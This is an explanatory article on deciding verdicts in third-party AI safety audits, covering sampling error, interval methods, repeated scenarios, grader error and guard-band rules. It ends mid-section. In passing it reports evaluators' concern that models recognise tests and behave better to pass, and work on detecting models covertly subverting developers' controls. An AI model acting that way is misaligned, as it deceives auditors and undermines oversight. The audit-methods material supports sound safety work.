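# Decision rules for inconclusive third-party audits of AI safety claims

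## What is an AI safety audit, and when is its result inconclusive?

In an AI safety audit, an outside organisation examines an AI system, or the company that builds it, to find out whether the company's safety claims are true. Many of these claims concern how often a system misbehaves, and an auditor can check them only by testing the system a limited number of times. The result is inconclusive when it is compatible both with the claim being true and with it being false.

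### Five harmful answers in 500 attempts

Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot gives a harmful answer to fewer than 2% of requests of a certain kind. An independent auditor makes 500 separate attempts to get a harmful answer and succeeds 5 times. The observed rate of harmful answers is 1.0%, which looks like a pass.

But 1.0% is only the observed rate, the share of harmful answers in the auditor's 500 attempts. The claim is about the true rate, the share of harmful answers the system would give over all requests of that kind. The claim is false if the true rate is at or above the 2% threshold. The auditor can't observe the true rate directly and tried only some of the possible requests, so the observed rate will usually differ from the true rate. This difference is called sampling error. The observed rate may be higher or lower than the true rate, and the auditor does not know which.

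How far off could the 1.0% be? Imagine a system with a true rate of exactly 2%, which therefore just fails. If the attempts are independent of one another, the number of harmful answers follows the binomial distribution, the same one that governs repeated tosses of a (very lopsided) coin. The chance of exactly k harmful answers in 500 attempts is

P(k) = C(500, k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(500 − k)

where C(500, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of 500. Such a system gives 10 harmful answers on average. Adding up the chances for k = 0 to k = 5 gives 0.065. A failing system would therefore do as well as this one, or better, in about 6.5% of audits, or roughly one in fifteen. For a system with a true rate of 3%, the figure drops to about one in 400. The result is good evidence against a very bad system and weaker evidence against one that sits at the limit.

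The 6.5% is the probability of seeing so few harmful answers if the true rate is 2%, not the probability that this chatbot fails its claim. To calculate the probability that it fails, the auditor would also need to know how common failing systems are among those that come up for audit, which auditors rarely know.

### False passes, false fails and the third verdict

To turn the count into a verdict, the auditor needs a decision rule, which determines how uncertainty affects the verdict. The crudest rule ignores uncertainty and passes the system if the observed rate is below 2% (9 harmful answers or fewer), and fails it otherwise. Even a careful auditor can make two kinds of error under this rule. The first is a false pass, where a system passes although its true rate misses the threshold. This happens about 46% of the time when the true rate is exactly 2%. The rule can also produce a false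 fail, where a system fails although it meets the claim. For example, a system with a true rate of 1% gives 10 or more harmful answers, and so fails, about 3% of the time.

An audit result is inconclusive when the evidence is too weak for the auditor to tell, without guessing, whether the chatbot's true rate of harmful answers is below 2%. The rate itself is either below 2% or not. If the auditor had made 5,000 attempts on the same chatbot and found 50 harmful answers, the observed rate would still be 1.0%, but the result would be clear. A chatbot with a true rate of 2% would produce 50 or fewer harmful answers in less than one such audit in a million.

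An inconclusive result may only mean that the test was too short, so it should not be read as "borderline" or "probably fine". An auditor who makes only 50 attempts will see no harmful answers about 36% of the time from a system at the 2% threshold, so a test that short would give no clear verdict even on an excellent system. Reasonable auditors could also disagree about the chatbot's 5 harmful answers in 500 attempts. An auditor who tolerates a 10% risk of a false pass at the threshold would pass the chatbot, while one who tolerates only 5% would call the result inconclusive.

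These calculations cover only sampling error, which shrinks as the number of attempts grows, while other errors do not. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the specific settings of the test (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). The same report describes evaluators' worry that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour to pass. If the chatbot behaves better for auditors than for customers, 5,000 attempts will give a more precise estimate of its rate under audit, which will still differ from its rate with customers.

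### Who does the testing

Developers run tests of this kind themselves, often with far more staff and computing power than any outsider has, but they lack credibility because they have an interest in the answer. Outsiders have fewer conflicts of interest but often too little access to judge the risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) builds its definition of an audit around this trade-off. It uses "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim is true and "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a system or its developer. A frontier AI audit is then rigorous third-party verification and evaluation work on the most capable systems, done with deep and secure access to non-public information. This definition excludes a company's internal audit department, however independent it is of the product teams.

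The standard is demanding, and Brundage and his co-authors wrote in January 2026 that auditing of this kind did not yet exist. There was, however, a small field of outside assessors. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Apollo Research are nongovernmental organisations that test frontier models, and Apollo concentrates on whether models covertly work against their developers. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are government bodies that have tested models before release. SecureBio covers biological risks. Newer organisations include Transluce, a research nonprofit, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), where Brundage works.

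These assessors have usually started late and had little time. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. NPR reported that SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the company's Astra model but received four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, states that 20 business days are often necessary. A short window limits how many attempts an auditor can make and grade, which makes an inconclusive result more likely.

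In the autumn of 2026 some developers began to let assessors work inside the company. Anthropic announced such an arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture in September. By mid-October it had also given a six-person METR team employee-level access, according to comments collected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. One commenter, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, doubted that six people could audit a frontier laboratory and called whatever they did not reach "sampling error dressed up as assurance". His worry about cases nobody would look at is strictly about coverage rather than sampling error, which concerns what one can infer from a sample about the cases it represents.

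OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors, whom it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their tasks differ a good deal:

- Apollo has placed six people at the company for four months, as it explains in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), to look for attempts by models to subvert their own or their successors' alignment and control mechanisms.
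- METR will carry out two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.
- Goodfire will analyse models while they are in training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce has six weeks on site to review the company's internal alignment evaluations, a plan it sets out in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

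The depth of this access is in dispute. Researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations.

### What kinds of claim auditors check

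The chatbot claim is unusually easy to check because it includes a number. Developers' claims have often been too vague to verify. Brundage and colleagues give this as one reason outside work has mostly measured systems and seldom confirmed specific claims. They add that the criteria for passing or failing an evaluation are often implicit. Without a threshold, an auditor cannot give any verdict, including an inconclusive one.

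A claim specific enough to test may concern the rate of some bad behaviour, as with the chatbot, or it may be stricter and allow none at all. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence to continue safely, and one of them is that models never attempted subversion during internal deployment. A single confirmed attempt refutes this claim, but a clean sample cannot establish it, because a model that attempts subversion in one task out of 200 would show none in 500 independent tasks about 8% of the time. The developer could search every record of internal use instead of a sample. That removes sampling error, but the claim then depends on whether the search would detect subversion. Another of Apollo's four claims is that subversive reasoning would be detected.

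For a claim that a dangerous capability is absent, one well-documented demonstration of the capability can be stronger evidence than hundreds of failed attempts, because the failures may only mean that the auditor did not know how to elicit it. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives the example of a claim that a model cannot meaningfully assist with the development of biological weapons. The worst behaviour that testers find is a lower bound on the worst the system can do. Better questions might reveal worse behaviour, but a larger sample of the same questions barely helps.

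Auditors also check whether a safeguard works, such as a filter that blocks requests for hacking help. A safeguard's failure rate depends on who is attacking it and how hard they try, so the claim has to specify the attack. It also has to specify what counts as one attempt, because a safeguard that rarely fails on a single attempt can still be likely to fail against an attacker who makes many. If 1% of attempts get through and an attacker can make 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

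For any of these claims, the outside party may repeat the developer's tests, use its own methods, or review the reasoning from results to conclusions. The Forum reports that assessors who repeat tests tend to pick results that are surprising, safety-critical or close to a decision threshold. This is a sensible use of limited time, but when the first result is close to a threshold, sampling error can put the second on the other side even if the system hasn't changed and neither team made a mistake.

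### The AI Assurance Levels

Audits also differ in how much a sceptical reader can rely on them. To show these differences, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rise with the auditor's access, evidence and methods.

| Level | Duration | Typical access and evidence | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system; a limited set of internal documents | Most of what the company states about itself |
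| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view of model internals; logs, safety documentation and staff interviews | That the areas sampled are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models and training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
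| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, several independent teams, unannounced inspections | That nobody has an evasion technique unknown to the designers of the checks |

The authors want every frontier AI system to receive at least an AAL-1 audit, and they think the leading developers should aim for AAL-2 soon. In January 2026 they considered the two highest levels not yet feasible. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, range from $300,000–600,000 for an AAL-1 engagement to several million dollars a year at the highest level. They count METR's review of Anthropic's own report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI looks more like AAL-2 because it lasted four months, though the restrictions on talking to staff are evidence against that classification.

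The definitions of the four levels do not include a standard of statistical confidence. The glossary defines an AAL by how confident a sceptical third party can be in the auditor's conclusions, which means confidence that the auditor examined the right things and that nobody misled it. The level definitions contain no minimum sample size, confidence interval or tolerated rate of false passes. The model conclusion for AAL-1 is "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks", with no figure attached to "reliably".

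The level of an audit therefore doesn't determine the strength of its statistical evidence. If an AAL-4 audit of the chatbot included the same 500 attempts and found the same 5 harmful answers, a system at the threshold would still do at least as well 6.5% of the time. An AAL-1 auditor with automated grading and a large query allowance could make 50,000 attempts and measure the rate of harmful answers very precisely, but the version tested may not be the one the company's customers are using.

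## How uncertain is a measured safety rate?

Auditors usually express the uncertainty in an observed rate as a confidence interval, a range computed from the sample. If an auditor repeated the whole audit many times and computed a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate, so the 95% describes the method rather than any single interval. The different methods for computing the interval produce nearly the same result when counts are large. For the chatbot with 5 harmful answers in 500 attempts, some methods produce an interval that includes a true rate of 2% and others don't.

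The developer claims only that the rate is below some limit, so the auditor mostly needs the one-sided 95% upper limit, which would lie above the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. The upper end of an ordinary 95% interval is somewhat higher, because that interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

### Four methods applied to 5 in 500

The textbook method assumes that observed rates scatter around the true rate in the bell curve of the normal distribution. If p̂ is the observed rate and n the number of attempts, the interval is

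p̂ ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval and 1.645 for a one-sided limit. The square root is the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error. For the chatbot it is 0.445 percentage points, so the upper limit is 1.0% + 1.645 × 0.445%, or 1.73%.

The weak point of this formula is that the standard error really depends on the true rate, which the auditor doesn't know, and the observed rate has to stand in for it. A chatbot with a true rate of 2% would have a standard error of 0.63 points. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids the substitution. It contains every candidate rate that lies within z standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error computed at the candidate. Solving for the two end points gives

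(p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The observed rate of 1.0% is 1.60 standard errors below a candidate rate of 2%, with the standard error calculated at 2%. The interval therefore includes 2%, and its upper limit is 2.04%.

The exact interval of Clopper and Pearson does without the bell curve and uses the binomial distribution directly. Its upper limit is the true rate θ at which a result of 5 or fewer harmful answers would have a probability of exactly 5%:

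Σ (k = 0 to 5) C(500, k) × θ^k × (1 − θ)^(500 − k) = 0.05

At θ = 2%, the left side is 6.5%, as before. It falls to 5% at a true rate of 2.09%, so 2.09% is the upper limit.

Bayesian methods start from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each true rate was before the test, and update it with the data. If the prior is a beta distribution with parameters a and b, then after k harmful answers in n attempts the updated (posterior) distribution is

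Beta(a + k, b + n − k)

A uniform prior (a = b = 1) treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely and gives Beta(6, 496). The Jeffreys prior (a = b = ½), a common default, puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100% and gives Beta(5.5, 495.5). A range taken from either distribution is called a credible interval. Unlike a confidence interval, it gives the probability that this chatbot's true rate lies within the range. Given the data and the prior, the probability that the true rate is below 2% is 93.6% with the uniform prior and 95.6% with the Jeffreys prior.

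| Method | 95% interval | One-sided 95% upper limit | Upper limit below 2%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.13% to 1.87% | 1.73% | Yes |
| Wilson | 0.43% to 2.32% | 2.04% | No |
| Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | 0.33% to 2.32% | 2.09% | No |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.44% to 2.31% | 2.09% | No |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0.38% to 2.18% | 1.96% | Yes |

An auditor needs a decision rule to turn an interval into a verdict. If the rule is to pass any system whose upper limit is below 2%, whether the chatbot passes depends only on which method the auditor uses to calculate the interval.

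The methods disagree partly because harmful answers come in whole numbers, so no cutoff gives a false-pass risk of exactly 5%. With the normal approximation or the Jeffreys prior, the upper limit is below 2% when there are 5 or fewer harmful answers, which gives a 6.5% risk of a false pass if the true rate is exactly 2%. With the Wilson or exact method, there must be 4 or fewer, and the risk is 2.8%. The exact method never allows a risk above the nominal 5%, while the other methods can give a risk above or below it.

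The two Bayesian answers differ because they use different priors. A uniform prior gives the developer's claim a 2% chance of being true before any testing, since rates below 2% make up 2% of the range. The Jeffreys prior gives it 9%. Both look low for a chatbot whose earlier versions may all have met the limit, and an auditor who used that history would give the claim a higher probability both before and after testing. The developer and its critics would then both have a reasonable interest in the choice of prior.

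### How the normal approximation fails

When AI evaluations report error bars, these usually come from the normal approximation, which relies on the central limit theorem. The theorem says that averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested how well the approximation works with small samples by simulating evaluations with known success rates. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 artificial data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 data sets in all. They then computed intervals by several methods and measured each method's coverage, which is the share of its intervals that contained the true rate.

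The normal intervals were too narrow, especially in the smallest samples. Even with 100 questions, the "95%" intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed data thousands of times, also contained it less often than they should. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated coverage at every sample size. The normal formula also gives an interval of zero width when a system never fails or always fails in testing, because the standard error is then zero. If the auditor of the chatbot had found no harmful answers in 500 attempts, the formula would have put the upper limit at 0%, while the exact upper limit is 0.60%.

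The normal approximation can still be inaccurate in an audit with 500 attempts. Bowyer and his co-authors direct their warning at evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points, but they don't name a sample size above which the approximation becomes safe. For rare failures, its accuracy depends heavily on the expected number of failures. If a chatbot has a true failure rate of 2%, normal 95% intervals from 500 attempts contain that rate in only 92.8% of audits. The whole interval lies below the true rate in 6.5% of audits and above it in 0.7%, so most of the errors make the system look safer than it is.

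Researchers agree less about what should replace it. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals and consider the exact method too conservative, meaning that its intervals are wider than necessary. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares methods by a score that combines coverage and width, finds that Wilson and Jeffreys do best on yes/no data, and chooses Wilson. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) is more favorable to the exact method. In its simulations, the exact interval almost always met its nominal coverage and was only modestly wider, whereas Wilson's coverage was usually within 2.5 percentage points of 95% but dropped to 89% in one extreme case.

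There is a good argument for using the exact interval in a safety audit. Researchers who compare models want intervals that are right on average, and for them an error in one direction is no worse than an error in the other. An auditor who checks a claim against a limit may care more about a guarantee that holds whatever the true rate is. In the chatbot example, that guarantee raises the upper limit only slightly, from 2.04% to 2.09%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the exact interval to the rate of harmful outputs and notes that when harmful outputs are rare, the lower limit stays at zero unless the sample is enormous. This matters mainly to an auditor who wants to show that a rate is not low, rather than confirm that it is.

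All of these methods assume that the auditor fixed the number of attempts in advance, that the attempts are independent of one another, and that every answer was graded correctly. Auditors who decide whether to continue based on the results so far need different intervals. Dependent attempts and grading mistakes often cause larger errors than the choice of formula does.

### When 500 tests are worth 135

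Suppose the auditor wrote 50 scenarios and ran each one 10 times, instead of writing 500 different requests. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so the repeats add some information, but runs of the same scenario tend to turn out alike. A scenario that exposes a gap in the chatbot's training may produce a harmful answer in half of its runs, while most other scenarios never produce one.

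Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of the total variation that lies between scenarios rather than between runs of the same scenario. It is 0 if the runs are as good as independent, and 1 if all runs of a scenario give the same result. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), an experiment with repeated coding tasks, gives the standard formula for what such a design is worth. With n scenarios run m times each, the effective sample size is

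nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 50 scenarios with 10 runs each and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 500 tests carry about as much information as 135 independent ones. The observed rate is still 1.0%, but Wilson's upper limit rises from 2.04% to about 3.7%, and no choice of method would bring the limit below 2%.

More repeats would barely help. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches n/ρ, which is 167 here, so even a million runs of the same 50 scenarios would be no more informative than 167 independent tests. Adding new scenarios would keep increasing the effective sample size.

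A correlation of 0.3 is probably a mild assumption. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured correlations between 0.59 and 0.95 for models on a code benchmark, which would make the auditor's 500 tests equivalent to between 79 and 52 independent ones. The correlation could well be different for rare failures on requests for harmful content, so an auditor should estimate it from the audit's own data. The correlation is highest at temperature 0, where models nearly always pick the most likely next word and repeated runs hardly differ. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, had 6,750 runs of 225 short vignettes at that setting. Counting every run as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small, so the study analysed one averaged result per vignette.

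Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought the usual remedy into this field from the social sciences. His clustered standard error adds to the ordinary one a term for every pair of results from the same group:

SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/N²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄) )

Here N is the total number of results, s_i and s_j are the scores of two results in the same group, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers all such pairs, each counted in both orders. The extra terms tend to cancel if results within a group are unrelated, but add up if they are positively correlated. Miller, who works at Anthropic, computed the clustered and ordinary standard errors for the company's models on three public benchmarks. On DROP, which asks many questions about each of 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. It was 1.9 times as large on a set of mathematics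 questions translated into several languages, and only 1.1 times as large on a second reading test.

Under this formula, two audits with the same number of harmful answers can have very different standard errors. If the 5 harmful answers came from five different scenarios, the clustered standard error is 0.42 percentage points, about the same as for independent tests. If all 5 came from a single scenario, it is 0.99 points. The estimate then depends entirely on one of the 50 scenarios, and a fresh set might easily have contained none like it, or three.

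Clustered standard errors still rely on the normal approximation, which in this case requires a large number of groups. When Bowyer and colleagues repeated their simulation with grouped questions, the clustered intervals also missed their nominal coverage in small samples. Only a Bayesian model that included the grouping had the right coverage at every sample size. It gives each group its own success rate, which varies around the overall rate, and estimates the amount of variation along with the other parameters. This matters for an auditor with 50 scenarios and a handful of failures.

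### A fixed list of questions or all questions like them

If the auditor ran the same 50 scenarios a million times, the result would be an almost perfectly precise measurement of how the chatbot behaves in those 50 scenarios. The ceiling of 167 reflects the remaining uncertainty about how it would behave in all the other scenarios the auditor could have written.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction formal. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued it in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3. It defines "benchmark accuracy" as performance on the fixed set of questions in a test and "generalized accuracy" as performance across all potential questions similar to those in the test. Evaluators commonly report a single percentage without specifying which they mean. The best estimate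 is often nearly the same for both, but the uncertainty differs.

The two standard errors can differ widely, as they do in the audit where one scenario produced all 5 harmful answers. As a measurement of the 50 scenarios, the 1.0% has a standard error of about 0.33 percentage points, because the only uncertainty is how often that one scenario fails. As a measurement of all scenarios of that kind, it has the standard error of 0.99 points given above. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of AI 800-3, describes the same effect in real data, where some pairs of models differed significantly on a benchmark's fixed questions but not on the wider population of questions.

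The developer's claim is about all requests of a certain kind, so the audit needs the generalized figure, which has the wider interval. Most safety claims are like this, because customers and attackers will send requests that are not on the auditor's list. The fixed-set figure is right only if the claim names the list, as when a developer states that a new version refuses a set of 50 known attacks. The auditor can then settle the claim by running each attack enough times.

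Even a generalized figure applies only to the population that the scenarios represent. If the auditor drew the scenarios at random from real customer requests, that population is clear. If a small team wrote them in a week, the population is something like "scenarios this team would think of", and the interval doesn't account for how those scenarios differ from what customers ask.

To estimate generalized accuracy, the report recommends considering generalized linear mixed models. For the chatbot, a simple version would be

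log(θ_i / (1 − θ_i)) = a + u_i

where θ_i is the failure rate in scenario i, a describes the chatbot's overall tendency to fail, and u_i describes how difficult that scenario is for it. The model treats the u_i as random draws from a bell curve whose width the auditor estimates from the data. That is how it learns about scenarios that nobody ran: they should be as varied as the ones in the sample.

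Keller and his co-authors tried such statistical models on the results of 22 language models on three question-answering benchmarks. The statistical models gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy to simple averages, but with narrower intervals. They also separated variation between questions from variation between runs of the same question. In one benchmark, the language models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. But their results on the table problems varied less from run to run and more from question to question. An auditor could use the same breakdown to decide whether to spend the remaining time on repeats or on new scenarios.

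The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as that difficulty follows a bell curve. NIST notes that the statistical models offer some ways to check these assumptions, but the checks need data, and five harmful answers are far too few to reveal the shape of a distribution. A bell curve may also fit badly when a few scenarios have very high failure rates and many have none. For an audit of rare failures, the distinction between the two kinds of accuracy is probably more useful than the statistical model.

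### When the grader makes mistakes

The count of 5 harmful answers, which we have so far treated as correct, could itself be wrong. Someone has to decide which of the 500 answers are harmful, and auditors often give that job to another language model. Suppose this grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers. Even if the chatbot never gave a harmful answer, the grader would flag about 5 of the 500, the same number the auditor observed.

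A grader can also err in the other direction and miss harmful answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct for both errors with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It needs two properties of the grader. Its sensitivity q₁ is the probability that it flags an answer that really is harmful, and its specificity q₀ is the probability that it lets a harmless answer through. The share of answers it flags, p, then consists of harmful answers it caught and harmless answers it flagged by mistake:

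p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for the true rate θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

If the grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and catches 90% of harmful ones, the corrected estimate for the chatbot is (0.01 + 0.99 − 1)/(0.99 + 0.90 − 1), which is zero. If it never flags a harmless answer but misses half of the harmful ones, the estimate is 0.01/0.5, or 2.0%, right at the threshold. So the same 5 flags could come from a perfect chatbot or from one that fails its claim, depending on the grader's error rates, which audit reports may not mention. A grader that wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers would give a negative estimate, a sign that its errors have hidden the chatbot's actual failure rate.

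The auditor has to estimate q₀ and q₁ as well, by having people grade a calibration sample of answers that the grader has also graded. This adds uncertainty of its own. If the calibration sample contains m₀ harmless and m₁ harmful answers, the variance (the square of the standard error) of the corrected rate is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

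When harmful answers are rare, the sensitivity term nearly vanishes because θ² is tiny, but the specificity term does not. If people checked 200 harmless answers and the grader had wrongly flagged 2 of them, the specificity term alone would be 2.5 times as large as the ordinary sampling term for 500 attempts. The standard error would be 0.94 percentage points instead of 0.445. In an example from Lee and colleagues with a much weaker grader, the interval is still 10 percentage points wide with about 200 calibration answers, even if the test itself is unlimited. That may be good enough for comparing two chatbots on general quality, but it is five times the range from 0% to the 2% threshold.

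The correction must also use error rates that apply to the answers under audit. Lee and his co-authors show that, unlike some rival methods, it remains unbiased when harmful answers are more common in the calibration sample than in the test sample, or the reverse, provided the grader's error rates are the same in both. If the error rates differ, for example because the new chatbot phrases its harmful answers more subtly, the estimate will be biased. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that this bias can become severe when q₀ + q₁ − 1 is small, that is, when the grader is not much better than chance.

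Asking the same grader again doesn't help much. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate each item ten times and found that the ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. The formula for this equivalent number is the same as for repeated scenarios, with a single item in place of the 50.

When failures are rare, people can read all the flagged answers, in this case only 5, and remove the false alarms. Harmful answers that the grader missed are harder to find because they could be anywhere among the other 495. If 13 of those were harmful, a random check of 100 would find none of them about 5% of the time. If the 5 flagged answers were harmful too, the chatbot's real count would be 18 in 500, or 3.6%. A low number of flags is therefore reassuring only if there is good evidence that the grader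 catches most harmful answers.

### Three successes in ten attempts

Real audits are often much smaller than 500 attempts, especially when each attempt is a long task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), which makes repeats expensive.

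The observed success rate is 30%, with an exact 95% interval of 7% to 65%. AISI later tested a newer version of the same model, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts (AISI, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*), giving an interval of 26% to 88%. The observed rate doubled, but the two intervals mostly overlap. If both versions were equally good and nine of the 20 attempts succeeded in total, the newer version would get at least six of those nine successes by chance about 18% of the time.

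These counts are therefore weak evidence that the newer version is better, but AISI had other evidence. The newer version completed a different simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, and it did so in 3 of 10 attempts. For "The Last Ones", AISI also published the average number of steps completed, which was 22 of 32 for the earlier version. This average uses more information from each attempt than a count of complete successes does.

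The small sample matters more for some claims than for others. A single success refutes the claim that the model cannot complete such an attack, however wide the interval. Neither result would settle a claim that the model succeeds less than half of the time, because both intervals include 50%. All ten attempts in each case were made on the same simulated network, which had no active defenders, so the intervals apply only to the success rate on that network.

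## What verdicts can an audit give?

For decades, laboratories that measure physical quantities have had to reach verdicts from uncertain results, as AI auditors do. A laboratory may have to decide whether a sample of waste water contains less mercury than a set limit, using an instrument that is off by an unknown amount. Measurement scientists have written rules for such decisions, and an AI auditor can adopt most of them. The main difference is that the laboratory's uncertainty comes from an imperfect instrument, while the auditor's is mostly sampling error.

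### Simple acceptance

The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) is the worldwide association of bodies that accredit laboratories. The most basic rule in its *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019) is called simple acceptance. It is the same crude rule that passes the chatbot if it gives 9 or fewer harmful answers and fails it otherwise.

Simple acceptance works well when the measured value is far from the limit. If the measured value is exactly on the limit and errors are equally likely in both directions, there is a 50% chance that the true value is on the wrong side. Laboratories therefore also call the rule "shared risk". The chatbot audit can come close to this worst case. With 9 harmful answers, the chatbot would pass at an observed rate of 1.8%, but an auditor who started from a uniform prior would see a 45% chance that its true rate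 is 2% or more.

Laboratories can control this risk by requiring a precise measurement first. In one of ILAC's examples, the customer accepts the rule only if the expanded uncertainty U is less than a third of the limit. U is usually twice the standard error, so the measured value plus or minus U gives roughly a 95% interval. For a chatbot with a true rate of 2%, 500 attempts give a standard error of 0.63 percentage points and a U of 1.25 points. This U is more than 60% of the limit, so 500 attempts are far too few for simple acceptance by that standard.

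### Guard bands

The other remedy is a guard band, a safety distance w between the limit and a stricter acceptance limit that the measured value has to meet:

acceptance limit = limit − w, where w = r × U

The multiplier r determines how much risk of a false pass remains. The table shows the guard bands ILAC lists and the highest risk it gives for each. The last two columns apply each rule to 500 attempts and a 2% threshold.

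| Rule | Guard band w | Highest risk according to ILAC | Harmful answers that still pass | Chance of a pass at a true rate of exactly 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six sigma | 3U | False pass below 1 in a million | No result passes | 0% |
| Three sigma | 1.5U | False pass below 0.16% | 0 | 0.004% |
| ILAC's rule of 2009 | U | False pass below 2.5% | 0 to 3 | 1.0% |
| ISO 14253-1 (2017) | 0.83U | False pass below 5% | 0 to 4 | 2.8% |
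| Simple acceptance | 0 | False pass below 50% | 0 to 9 | 46% |
| "Uncritical" | −U | False fail below 2.5% | 0 to 16 | 97% |

ILAC's percentages assume that measurement errors follow a bell curve. The last column uses the binomial distribution, so it doesn't match them exactly. Under the strictest rule, the chatbot would need an observed rate below −1.76%, so it could not pass even with no harmful answers. A very wide guard band makes sense only when the measurement uncertainty is very small compared with the limit.

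An auditor who borrows these rules should calculate U at the threshold rather than the observed rate. The standard error at the observed rate of 1.0% is only 0.445 points, which would raise the acceptance limit under the 0.83U rule from 0.96% to 1.26%, and the chatbot would pass with its 5 harmful answers.

The bottom row of the table has a negative guard band, which puts the acceptance limit on the far side of the threshold, so the system fails only if there is strong evidence against it. Police use the same approach for speeding tickets. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012) gives an example in which the speed limit is 100 km/h and the radar has a standard error of 2%. An officer who wants to be 99.9% certain that a driver broke the limit should write a ticket only at a measured speed of 107 km/h or more.

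### Four verdicts instead of two

All the rules so far have only two verdicts. ILAC also describes a rule with four, which places a guard band on each side of the limit:

- **Pass:** the measured value is below the limit by more than the guard band.
- **Conditional pass:** it is below the limit but inside the guard band.
- **Conditional fail:** it is above the limit but inside the upper guard band.
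- **Fail:** it is above the limit by more than the guard band.

With a guard band of 0.83U, the chatbot would pass with 0 to 4 harmful answers, pass conditionally with 5 to 9, fail conditionally with 10 to 15 and fail with 16 or more. It gave 5 harmful answers, so it would pass conditionally. An unconditional pass or fail has at most about a 5% risk of being wrong. For either conditional verdict, the risk can reach 50% if the result is close to the limit.

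The same measured value can therefore pass under one rule but not under another. A result of four harmful answers passes with a guard band of 0.83U but not with one of U, so ILAC expects the laboratory and its customer to agree on the rule before anyone takes a measurement.

### What a laboratory's report has to state

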